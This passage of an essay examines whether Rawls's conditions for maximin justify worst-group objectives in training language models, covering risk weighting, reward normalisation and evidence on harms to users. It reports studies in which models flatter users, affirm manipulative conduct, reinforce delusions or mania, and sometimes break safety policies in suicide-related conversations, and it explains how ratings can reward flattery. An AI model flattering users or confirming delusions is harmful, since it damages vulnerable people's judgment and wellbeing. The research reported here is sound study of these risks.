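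Complete ignorance of one's identity therefore does not require maximin, even for someone who dislikes uncertainty. But the alternative rule has a drawback for reward learning, because it rescales utilities so that each person's worst possible result counts as 0 and their best as 1. A person who would barely notice which policy the developer chose then counts as much as one whose health depended on it, and Rawls's other two conditions are about that difference in stakes.

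### Caution when the probabilities are known

If the argument for prioritizing the worst-off rested only on unknown probabilities, every new survey would weaken it. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, distinguishes ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad results even when the probabilities are known.

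Buchak's example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the day is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the expected value is 4. Equivalently, the visitor is sure of at least 2, has a 0.8 chance of gaining 1 more, and has a 0.4 chance of gaining a further 3. A risk-avoidant person gives the uncertain gains less weight than their probabilities, say 0.64 and 0.16, and so values the trip at 3.12. A person unsure of the forecast instead calculates several expected values, which range from 3.3 to 4.7 in the example, and leans towards the lower ones.

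The weights 0.64 and 0.16 are the squares of the probabilities. The same weighting can be applied to the three policies, assuming the minority is known to be exactly 10 per cent of users. The chooser is sure of at least the minority's benefit and has a 0.9 chance of the majority's extra benefit, so the extra benefit gets a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. The best-average policy is then worth 4 + 0.81 × 6 = 8.86, the compromise 8.92 and the worst-group policy about 6.9. Moderate risk avoidance is therefore enough to move the choice from the best-average policy to the compromise, even when the shares are known. The worst-group policy would come first only if the chooser gave a 90 per cent chance a weight below about 0.16.

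In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for the difference principle than ambiguity aversion, because it picks out the facts that should matter to people who hold the principle. Someone who cares about a badly served minority presumably cares how badly it is served, and would still care after learning its exact size. The paper also shows how either attitude can support giving the worst case more, but not all, of the attention.

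Buchak has also argued for caution on behalf of other people. In her example, as Stefánsson describes it, a stranger needs one of two medical treatments, and you don't know how the stranger feels about risk. If the treatments are otherwise about equally good, you should choose the less risky one. A developer is in a similar position towards users. But Buchak requires caution only "within reason", and a reasonable person could hardly insist on giving up 2.6 units to protect against a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.5.

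### What remains unknown at each level

For a single output, the condition mostly fails. A developer can estimate who is likely to be reading and test how often answers to common questions go wrong. Uncertainty about the probabilities also matters less for one output than for many. If a user is as likely to be someone the policy always suits as someone it never suits, the chance that the next answer suits them is one half, the same as if every answer were known to have a one-half chance of suiting them. Rare prompts are an exception, because there may be too few examples to test.

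The same uncertainty matters more over one user's history, because a user who gets one unsuitable answer will keep getting them. An estimate that is precise enough for one output can also be too imprecise for a year of outputs. If a developer tests 10,000 outputs and finds no serious error, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A person who receives 7,300 outputs a year could still expect as many as two serious errors. To lower that limit to one error a year per hundred such users, the developer would need about 2.2 million test outputs without a serious error.

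This ignorance is real, but measurement could remove most of it. A developer could randomly assign accounts to models trained with different objectives and follow the users for a year. Manski points out that randomised experiments are informative because they treat people equally before assignment and unequally after it. Medical ethics allows them only when nobody knows in advance which treatment is better, and a developer who says the probabilities are unavailable can hardly claim to know which objective is better. At this level, Rawls's condition holds only until someone runs such a study, and a developer who never runs one has a weak claim to rely on the condition.

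Rawls's condition comes closest to holding for a whole deployment. A developer can still measure the sizes of the groups, but an experiment on individual accounts can't show what happens when nearly everyone uses the same model, or how it affects people who don't use it. Trials that assign whole schools or towns would help measure effects that stay local. Changes in how a society argues, learns or chooses its leaders might take decades, and there is no second society for comparison. Here a developer may be unable even to list the possible outcomes, as Rawls's parties were. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* notes that people routinely invoke the precautionary principle, which prioritizes avoiding catastrophe, for large social decisions of this kind in environmental and health policy.

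Deep ignorance of this sort still gives little reason to choose the worst-group objective. A chooser applying maximin must know which option has the better worst case, and someone who cannot list the possible outcomes of either objective doesn't know that. The worst-group objective protects people against the risk of belonging to a badly served group, which is the risk a developer can measure best. It offers no particular protection against a harm to society that appears in nobody's ratings. A developer worried about such harms would do better to release a model gradually, watch for effects and keep the ability to withdraw it.

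## Do gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little?

Rawls's second condition is that the chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that the maximin rule guarantees. Whether this is true of people who use a language model depends on what they are guaranteed. Someone assured of a good answer may hardly care about a slightly better one, but if the guarantee is only a polite refusal, nearly all the benefit a user could get is above that minimum.

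### What the minimum could be

Rawls's table of gains and losses shows a guaranteed minimum of $500. Ratings don't come with a guaranteed minimum, so a developer has to choose one. Economists who estimate rewards from people's choices have the same problem, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some of their solutions. Economists may assign a reward of zero to doing nothing, to the status quo or to some outside option. They may also set the average reward across all actions to zero or, in medicine, measure rewards relative to standard care.

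Refusing to answer is an easy minimum for a language model to guarantee. But the second condition then fails almost automatically, because everything useful the model does is a gain above that minimum.

Suppose a developer measures each group's reward relative to the average that group gets from the reference model, which represents the status quo. Leaving the model unchanged would give every group zero and incur no KL penalty, so the best policy under the worst-group objective must give every group at least zero. If the reward models are accurate, this guarantees only that no group will get worse answers on average than before. If the reference model served speakers of some language badly, they could go on being served badly.

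An acceptable standard of service is closer to what Rawls had in mind. It might require a correct answer that the person can understand, with no dangerous omissions. For many questions, people would want little more. But maximising the minimum doesn't ensure that the minimum is acceptable, because even the best available policy may fall short for some group.

(Rawls's own benchmark for judging whether cooperation benefits everyone was equality, as Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out. Equal division is hard to apply to answers, which a model can give to one person without taking them from another.)

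A developer therefore faces a trade-off, since a higher minimum leaves less to gain above it but is harder to guarantee. The maximin argument needs a minimum that is both secure and satisfactory.

### Barry, Buchanan and Kaufman on the satisfactory minimum

Rawls held that his two principles secure a satisfactory minimum. Brian Barry (1973) and Allen Buchanan (1980) objected that he left this minimum undefined. The difference principle makes the worst-off as well off as possible, but in a very poor society they might still be miserable. If they are already so well off that they hardly want more, there is little reason to keep improving their position. Someone who accepts the second condition therefore has a reason to secure a satisfactory minimum, but not obviously to maximise it.

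Rawls made a similar complaint about rival "mixed conceptions," which keep the equal liberties but replace the difference principle with a restricted form of average utility. According to a commentary posted by Wolff (2019), Rawls argued that these views must set a social minimum and can do so only on ad hoc grounds. His own argument has the same weakness if it relies on a satisfactory level that he never specified.

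Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, replies that the critics misidentify the minimum. As his title indicates, the parties want a satisfactory conception of justice. He argues that the minimum isn't a level of primary goods and that the difference principle doesn't supply it. This fits the view that the maximin argument mainly supports the equal liberties and fair opportunity.

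If Kaufman is right, Rawls did not need to name an adequate income. But Kaufman's reply doesn't help worst-group training, which, like the difference principle, maximises a quantity. On his reading, the counterpart of Rawls's minimum would be a set of protections for every user, such as never receiving a dangerous dose, and a developer would have to secure those by means other than worst-group training.

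Other critics reject the second condition itself. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* treats it as a special psychological assumption, and calls it a myth that Rawls "proved by game theory" that maximin is the best strategy for prudent people. A developer has to find out what users care about, whereas Rawls could stipulate this for his parties.

### Why comparisons can't show who is worst off

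Suppose a developer has fitted separate reward models to groups A and B and is choosing between answers y1 and y2. The second row of the table adds 5 to B's reward for each answer.

| Rewards | y1 (A, B) | y2 (A, B) | Maximin picks | Sums for y1 and y2 | Sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | y2 | 2 and 4 | y2 |
| With 5 added to B | (2, 5) | (1, 8) | y1 | 7 and 9 | y2 |

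In both rows, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that A's raters choose y1 73 per cent of the time and B's raters choose y2 95 per cent of the time. The developer therefore could not determine which row is correct from any number of comparisons, even though maximin selects a different answer in each.

A policy can also mix the two answers. If it gives y1 a fraction *q* of the time and the developer adds *c* to B's rewards, then A gets 1 + *q* on average and B gets 3 + *c* − 3*q*. Ignoring the KL penalty, the worst-group objective makes these equal when it can, which gives

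*q* = (2 + *c*) / 4 for *c* between −2 and 2.

With *c* = 0 the policy gives each answer half the time. With *c* = 2 it always gives y1, and with *c* = −2 it always gives y2. Every possible mixture is the best policy for some value of *c*, and the ratings give no reason to prefer one value to another.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It considers rules that rank answers the same way under every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. Adding a different constant to each group's rewards can't change such a rule's ranking. If the possible answers are varied enough, the rule's preference between two answers must then depend only on how much each group gains or loses by switching. The value of two changes together is therefore the sum of their separate values and, under mild conditions,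 only a weighted sum of rewards has this property. This rules out maximin and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. The theorem is about what a developer can work out from comparisons, so it doesn't show that maximin would be unfair if the developer knew how well off each group was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out what information each kind of rule requires. Maximin requires level comparisons, such as whether Ann is better off with one answer than Bob is with another. A sum requires unit comparisons, such as whether Ann's gain is twice Bob's loss. A rule that counts how many people fall below a threshold requires only a zero point for each person. Rawls's second condition requires a zero point, to define when someone has enough, and a measure of what they could gain beyond it.

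### The sum depends on each group's scale

Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which answer has the higher sum, but multiplying them by a constant can. Suppose B's raters are in a hurry and less careful, so they choose y2 only 68 per cent of the time, though the answers are worth just as much to B's members as before. The gap between B's fitted rewards for the two answers falls from 3 to 0.75, and y1 now has the higher sum, by 2 to 1.75.

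A common unit would solve this problem. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable if there is some good in which everyone's utility can be measured. For people who use a model at work, that good might be minutes saved. But if people's preferences differ too much, no assignment of utilities has a common unit.

Engineers face a version of this problem when they combine several reward signals. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one of two signals dominated training by roughly a factor of ten because its numbers were larger. The method in *MO-GRPO* (2025) avoids this because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the result. Ignoring scale is sensible when the differences in scale are accidental, but it also removes any real difference in stakes.

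*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes a system for planning tasks on mobile devices, points out that dividing each component of a reward by its own standard deviation changes its weight and can alter which attempt ranks highest. When every attempt at a task succeeds, only efficiency differs, and dividing by its small standard deviation would make minor differences look large. The system therefore uses a minimum divisor of √(p(1 − p)), where p is a high success rate. If p is 0.9, the divisor is 0.3, and efficiency scores with a standard deviation of 0.01 end up with one of about 0.03 instead of 1. The designers in effect decided that gains beyond success matter little. Someone has to make the same decision about answers that are already adequate, because comparisons between answers don't determine how much further gains matter.

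### What normalisation assumes

Developers who use a worst-group objective usually normalise each group's rewards first. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, explain why this is crucial. If one group's reward is lower than another's for every answer, the policy will depend largely on that group and ignore the others. Some methods subtract the group's lowest reward, while others subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues instead replace *r* with

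*r* − β log E[e^(*r*/β)],

where E is an average over the reference model's answers. This removes any added constant. When β is large, the formula puts zero near the group's average reward from the reference model, and when β is small, near the reward of the group's favourite answer. A setting that controls how far the policy may drift therefore also affects which group counts as worst off.

The next table applies several normalisations to the rewards of A and B. It assumes that the reference model gives each answer half the time, and again leaves out the KL penalty on the final policy.

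| Normalisation | How often the best mixture gives y1 | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Worst answer is 0 | 75% | How bad the worst answer is |
| Reference average is 0 | 50% | How well the reference model serves them |
| Wang and colleagues, β = 1 | 32% | A level between the reference average and the best answer |
| Best answer is 0 | 25% | How good the best answer is |
| Worst is 0, best is 1 | 50% | Both the worst and the best |
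| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 50% | Both the average and the spread |

The sum is highest for y2 under the first four normalisations, which only shift rewards. Under the last two, which also rescale them, y1 and y2 have equal sums.

A scale from 0 to 1 assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The encyclopedia's example is a modest person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. It isn't clearly fair to treat the cheap meal and the caviar as the same level of welfare. Measures based on resources or primary goods are less open to this objection. For a language model, a developer could record whether the answer was correct, whether the user understood it and whether it helped them finish the task. This would also be closer to Rawls, who compared people's shares of primary goods.

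Another approach avoids comparing reward levels across groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the expected reward from its own best policy minus the expected reward from the shared policy. Any constant added to the group's rewards appears in both terms and cancels. In the earlier example of three policies for a majority and a minority, this rule selects the compromise policy.

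Otsuka gives a moral reason to care about such differences. He argues that a justification of the difference principle should be sensitive to whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been, and he thinks both Rawls and the utilitarians overlook this. But a group with a large regret may still be much better off than everyone else, so minimising regret is a different aim from helping the worst-off. It also still requires a common unit.

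### How much people value better answers

Accurate utilities would already reflect how little people cared about extra gains. Suppose a bad answer is worth 0 to someone, an adequate one 10 and an excellent one 10.1. A guaranteed adequate answer is then worth 10, while a 95 per cent chance of an excellent answer and a 5 per cent chance of a bad one is worth about 9.6. Maximising the average leads to the cautious choice here without any special rule.

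Maximizing the true average protects the minority even in an example from Shirali and colleagues that seems to call for maximin. Ninety percent of users slightly prefer y2, valuing it at 1 and y1 at 0.5. The other 10% find y2 offensive, valuing it at −10 and y1 at 0.5. The true average is −0.1 for y2 and 0.5 for y1, so maximizing it selects y1. Standard training picks y2, as in a similar example from Aouad and colleagues, but better measurement may be enough to correct this.

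Bradley-Terry rewards can easily overstate gains above adequacy. If 95 of 100 raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the fitted gap in reward is 2.9. The gap between the safe and dangerous doses in the earlier example was only 0.85.

Comparisons can even fail to show whether raters care which answer they get. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider data with one comparison from each rater. If everyone is indifferent between two answers, each wins half the time. The same happens if half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Rawls's second condition holds when everyone is indifferent, because nobody has much to gain from either answer, but it may fail badly when raters are split.

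A developer who wants to maximise the average reward can fall far short of that goal if they don't know how strongly people care. Halpern and colleagues put everyone's rewards between 0 and 1 and use η for how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in reward. When η is large, no rule that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best achievable average. Standard reward learning without a KL penalty can guarantee no more than about 1/η. If η is 20, these limits are roughly a tenth and a twentieth. Both describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

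Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, asking each rater to choose the best of three answers can reveal how preferences vary across the population. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for two comparisons per rater. They add that the time a rater takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

Developers can also ask raters whether an answer is slightly better or much better. This would measure the size of gains but not show when a person has enough. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), even a model that learns the strength of preferences fixes utilities only up to an added constant. To find the zero point, a developer could borrow from approval voting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as marking each option as acceptable or not. Raters would then mark which answers were good enough, although they might set different standards.

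There is some indirect evidence that gains above a tolerable level matter. In the autocomplete experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues, median satisfaction with the minority dialect was above the middle of the scale even without robust training. Robust training raised satisfaction only slightly, but many more people said they would keep using the system. However, some people may have found the original system inadequate, which a median can't show.

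The evidence on what majorities lose is also limited, because the MaxMin-RLHF experiments didn't include a steep trade-off between groups. Shirali and colleagues give an invented example with three equally large groups and summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
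| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If the levels are comparable, the worst-group objective always gives the medium summary, and every group gets a reward of 1. Tossing a coin between short and long would give the first two groups 2 each on average and the third group 0. The medium summary is a good choice if 1 is adequate, 0 is not, and the first two groups care little about having more. But if they cared that little, a reward of 4 would be too high. If the rewards are accurate, the second condition fails for two-thirds of the users.

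### One answer, a year of answers and a whole deployment

The second condition often holds for a single everyday answer, provided the user can count on an adequate one. Someone who has received sound advice about sleep loses very little if a better-written version was possible. The worst-group objective doesn't itself guarantee an adequate answer, because it protects a group's average and not each answer. The condition also fails for some questions. An adequate reply about a persistent headache might recommend rest and seeing a doctor if it continues, while a better one might recognise signs of a serious illness.

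Over a year, the condition usually fails for people who use a model heavily. If better answers save someone 30 seconds each and they receive 20 a day, they save about 61 hours a year. That is a week and a half of full-time work, which most people would care about even though hardly anyone would care about 30 seconds. A person who asks two questions a month would save only 12 minutes a year, so the condition may still hold for them. The benefit of each better answer can also change over time. A cook who already has a good recipe for rice gains little from another, while a student who understands one lesson better may find the next one easier.

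The total gain across a deployment can be large even when each person gains very little. If 100 million users each save one minute a year, together they save about 1.7 million hours. A defender of maximin can reply that nobody would notice the minute, and that adding up trivial benefits doesn't make them important to anyone. This is a good reply within Rawls's argument, because the imagined chooser will be one user and receive one person's share.

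But the defender must then count the minority's gains per person too. In the example with three policies, moving from the compromise to the best policy for the worst-off group gives each member of the minority 0.5 and takes 2.6 from each member of the majority. Even before counting the people in each group, the loss per person is about five times the gain.

A small average gain may also consist of very large gains for a few people. Suppose better answers lead one user in 100,000 to a treatment that adds ten years to their life. The average gain is less than an hour per user, but among 100 million users, a thousand gain ten years each. A chooser who might be one of them could not dismiss gains above the minimum as trivial. To claim that the condition holds for a deployment, a developer would need evidence of how the benefits are spread as well as their average size.

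## Are any outcomes intolerable?

Rawls's third condition is that the options a chooser rejects have outcomes one can hardly accept. His examples were slavery, serfdom and serious losses of liberty. The parties in the original position want above all to remain free to shape and revise their aims, including their deepest ones. A serf can't do that, so the parties refuse to trade basic liberties for more income.

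Rawls's reasoning suggests that a language model's output, or a year of its outputs, is intolerable if it causes a person to lose their life, health or freedom, or their ability to judge for themselves what to believe and want. The condition also requires comparing the options. If the average and worst-group objectives carry the same risk of an intolerable outcome, that risk gives no reason to prefer either.

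### What most conversations put at risk

Ordinary outputs are far from intolerable. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77 per cent of use, while only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A worse answer usually wastes a little of someone's time or leads to a disappointing dinner. But the topic alone doesn't determine how serious a bad answer would be, since practical guidance can mean a recipe or advice about chest pain.

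*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Rawls's concern by measuring how often conversations with Anthropic's Claude could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The potential for this was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about healthcare, and below 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. The serious risks are therefore concentrated in a small part of a model's use, and a developer learns little about them from a typical pair of rated answers.

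### How many people are in crisis

The clearest candidates for intolerable outcomes are replies to people in a mental health crisis. The rates in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies these rates to a billion weekly users. ChatGPT had passed that number by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

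| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, and the shares may have changed since October 2025. The yearly totals depend on whether the same people are in crisis each week. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year would be 0.15 per cent if they are the same people, and 7.8 per cent if they are different people every week.

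The rates are also hard to measure. OpenAI estimates that 5 messages in 10,000 contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 99 per cent of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest, two-thirds of the messages it flagged would be false alarms. Measured rates depend on the definition too. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, in which 0.21 per cent counted as mental health conversations under a strict definition that required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem.

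OpenAI's figures count people in crisis, and most of them may receive good replies. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model. Suppose real conversations went equally well, each of the 1.5 million people received ten replies, and failures were independent. About 143,000 people a week would still get at least one reply that broke the policies, compared with nearly 1.2 million with the earlier model. Many of these failures might do no harm, but the number shows why a 1 per cent failure rate is still too high.

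Some of the outcomes are as bad as any that Rawls described. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a 29-year-old woman died by suicide after confiding for months in ChatGPT, which played the part of a therapist. Neither her parents nor her human therapist knew how serious her condition was. Digital Trends, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations. Such reports can't establish what these people would have done without a chatbot.

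Newer models do much better in tests. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Depending on the model, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of the users as difficult cases, so these rates should overstate failures in everyday use.

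A smaller test was less encouraging. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts. The chatbot did not reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help, and alerts to parents came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

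### Harsanyi's plane

With a billion users, some output will almost certainly contribute to a disaster. Someone might infer that every output carries an intolerable risk and that developers should therefore always follow maximin. A good test of that inference is Harsanyi's example of the dull job in New York and the excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The table is based on the one in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*.

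| Choice | The plane crashes | The plane arrives |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

Maximin forbids the flight, and by the same reasoning, Harsanyi added, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

Someone who maximises expected utility would weigh the risk of death against the gain from the better job. Let the poor job be worth 0, the excellent job 1 and death −L. Flying is then better whenever the chance of a crash is below 1/(1 + L). Even if death is a million times as bad as the excellent job is good, the person should fly if the chance of a crash is below about one in a million.

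Rawls could accept this, because the example doesn't meet his other two conditions. Plane accident rates are well known, and the better job matters a great deal to the person. The example therefore doesn't refute his account of when maximin makes sense, but it does show that a possible disaster isn't enough on its own to justify maximin.

Harsanyi had to assume that the person had no chance of dying in New York. Without that assumption, the worst outcome of either job is death, and maximin no longer favours staying. The same problem arises with the outputs of language models. An answer about a headache has a tiny chance of contributing to a death, but so does a refusal, because the user might have needed advice to see a doctor. If a developer considered every conceivable result, nearly all outputs would have the same worst case.

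The size of the risk therefore matters. Suppose each output has a one in ten million chance of contributing to the user's death. A person who receives 7,300 outputs a year then faces a grave yearly risk of about one in 1,400. If the chance per output is one in ten billion, the yearly risk is about one in 1.4 million, which many people would accept for a useful service. Among a billion such users, about 730 would still die each year. A developer has a very strong reason to prevent those deaths, but an average that gave them their true weight would provide that reason without maximin.

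### Why developers forbid the worst outputs

In practice, developers deal with severe outputs mainly by setting rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, its October 2025 update made several of these rules more explicit. A model should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, and pay attention to indirect signs that someone may harm themselves. The company also writes detailed guides to ideal and undesired answers, has outside experts review them, and trains its models to direct people to crisis lines.

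Fixed rules suit the worst outputs because raters disagree so little about them. Suppose every group of raters gives −1,000 to an answer that encourages suicide and 5 to a supportive one. The average and worst-group objectives both select the supportive answer, so the developer's choice between them doesn't change the result.

Scores alone also cannot reliably exclude an output. Under the standard objective, a low score makes an answer rarer but does not rule it out. In the earlier medicine example, the dangerous dose scored 0.85 less than the safe one. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the trained policy still gives the dangerous dose about 200 times in a million. A developer who forbids the answer can test for it and block it, and it stays unacceptable however highly raters score it. The rule can still fail, as the 1 per cent of policy breaches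 in OpenAI's tests shows.

A worst-group objective would be a poor substitute, because people in crisis are a tiny part of almost any group. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of a group's members are in crisis, 1 per cent of those receive a harmful reply, and each harmful reply does 1,000 units of harm. The group's average falls by 0.015. A change in style that gave each member a benefit of 0.02 would outweigh that loss.

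People do disagree about less extreme cases. When clinicians judged whether replies to people in serious distress were desirable, they agreed between 71 and 77 per cent of the time. If each had called half the replies undesirable at random, they would have agreed 50 per cent of the time. Transluce describes creative writing as a grey area. Recent models will still help with a story about suicide when details suggest that it may be about the user. A strict ban might protect some of those users, but it would also obstruct novelists. Groups of raters could reasonably disagree about this, but evidence about who gets hurt seems more relevant than how many people in each group like the story.

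### Effects that build up over time

A fixed rule works best when someone can recognise a harmful answer by reading it. Flattery is harder to catch because a single flattering reply looks harmless and may well be.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers made participants less inclined to act to benefit others. In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

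People who talked to the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral AI, though they spent just as much time with others. They became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral one did.

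A loss of 0.19 points in satisfaction is worth preventing, especially if it lasts or grows, but it is far less severe than serfdom. The researchers instructed their model to agree with people, so a commercial model that flatters less might have a smaller effect.

**Attachment.** Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted an open model's activations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The conversations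 had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health over the four weeks.

These averages describe mild attachment, but they may hide a few people in real trouble. OpenAI told the press that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. A share of 1 per cent would be 10,000 in every million. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which people said they couldn't make decisions without the model, or asked it whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the user's support from other people had collapsed. For someone in that position, dependence could be severe enough to meet Rawls's condition.

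Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, using a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than giving it up for one day, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile, and people reported more in-person contact. The difference persisted two weeks after the trial ended, but the researchers found no effect on emotional state or wider well-being.

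The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, which could have affected their answers. Among those in the two-week group who finished, 81 per cent complied fully. By contrast, *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (News, 2026) describes an observational study in which Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users and found almost no relationship between how much they used it and how well they said their lives were going. This can't rule out harm, since loneliness may itself affect how much people use Claude. Neither study shows that an average user suffers anything intolerable.

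The evidence that comes closest to meeting Rawls's condition concerns people who develop distorted beliefs about reality or let an AI make important decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 per cent, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.048 per cent there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent there were signs that the user had acted against their own values.

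At 100 million conversations a day, those last two rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. In some such conversations, people reported ending relationships or losing money after Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory. Others sent their partner a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Regretting a message is painful but usually bearable. A lasting delusion that leads someone to lose their family, savings or health is close to what Rawls meant by an intolerable outcome, because it damages the person's ability to run their own life.

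The study can't show how many people this happens to, because it examined each conversation separately. If signs of distorted belief appeared at random among users who had two conversations a day, about 30 per cent of them would have at least one such conversation in a year. If the same people kept having these conversations, far fewer would be affected, but much more seriously. Only the second pattern would clearly meet the condition. The classifiers also made mistakes, and the study missed any harm that users never mentioned.

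Sharma and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that people who use AI assistants produce more similar work. If everyone's stories or plans became alike, a society might lose ideas it needed. That is a serious concern for a deployment as a whole, but similar texts aren't evidence that anyone has suffered an outcome they could hardly accept.

Poor autocomplete for a minority dialect, as in the experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues, is an inconvenience. It would be much more serious if a model misunderstood speakers of a dialect when they described symptoms, or if an employer or court relied on the model's judgement of them. Rawls's condition could then hold for those speakers, but satisfaction with autocomplete doesn't show how often the condition holds.

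### When raters like what harms them

A few people probably face intolerable outcomes from using language models over time. The maximin argument also requires the worst-group objective to protect them, but that objective uses only their ratings. In the 2025 experiments on flattery, people rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one said it gave the most objective advice.

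An example with invented numbers shows what this does to training.

| Replies | Rating, group A | Rating, group B | Benefit over a year, A | Benefit over a year, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The lowest rating is 7 for flattering replies and 6 for balanced ones, so the worst-group objective selects flattery. The average objective does the same. Balanced replies benefit each group more over a year, so both objectives should have selected them. Any rule that follows the ratings whenever all groups agree will make this mistake, so a more egalitarian rule can't correct it.

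Real groups would not all prefer flattery, and a group that disliked it might shift a worst-group objective towards balance. But the objective would be responding to that group's dislike, and flattery may do the most harm to people in another group. If those people are delighted with it, their ratings will make them look like the best-served users, and training for the worst-off group will give them less weight.

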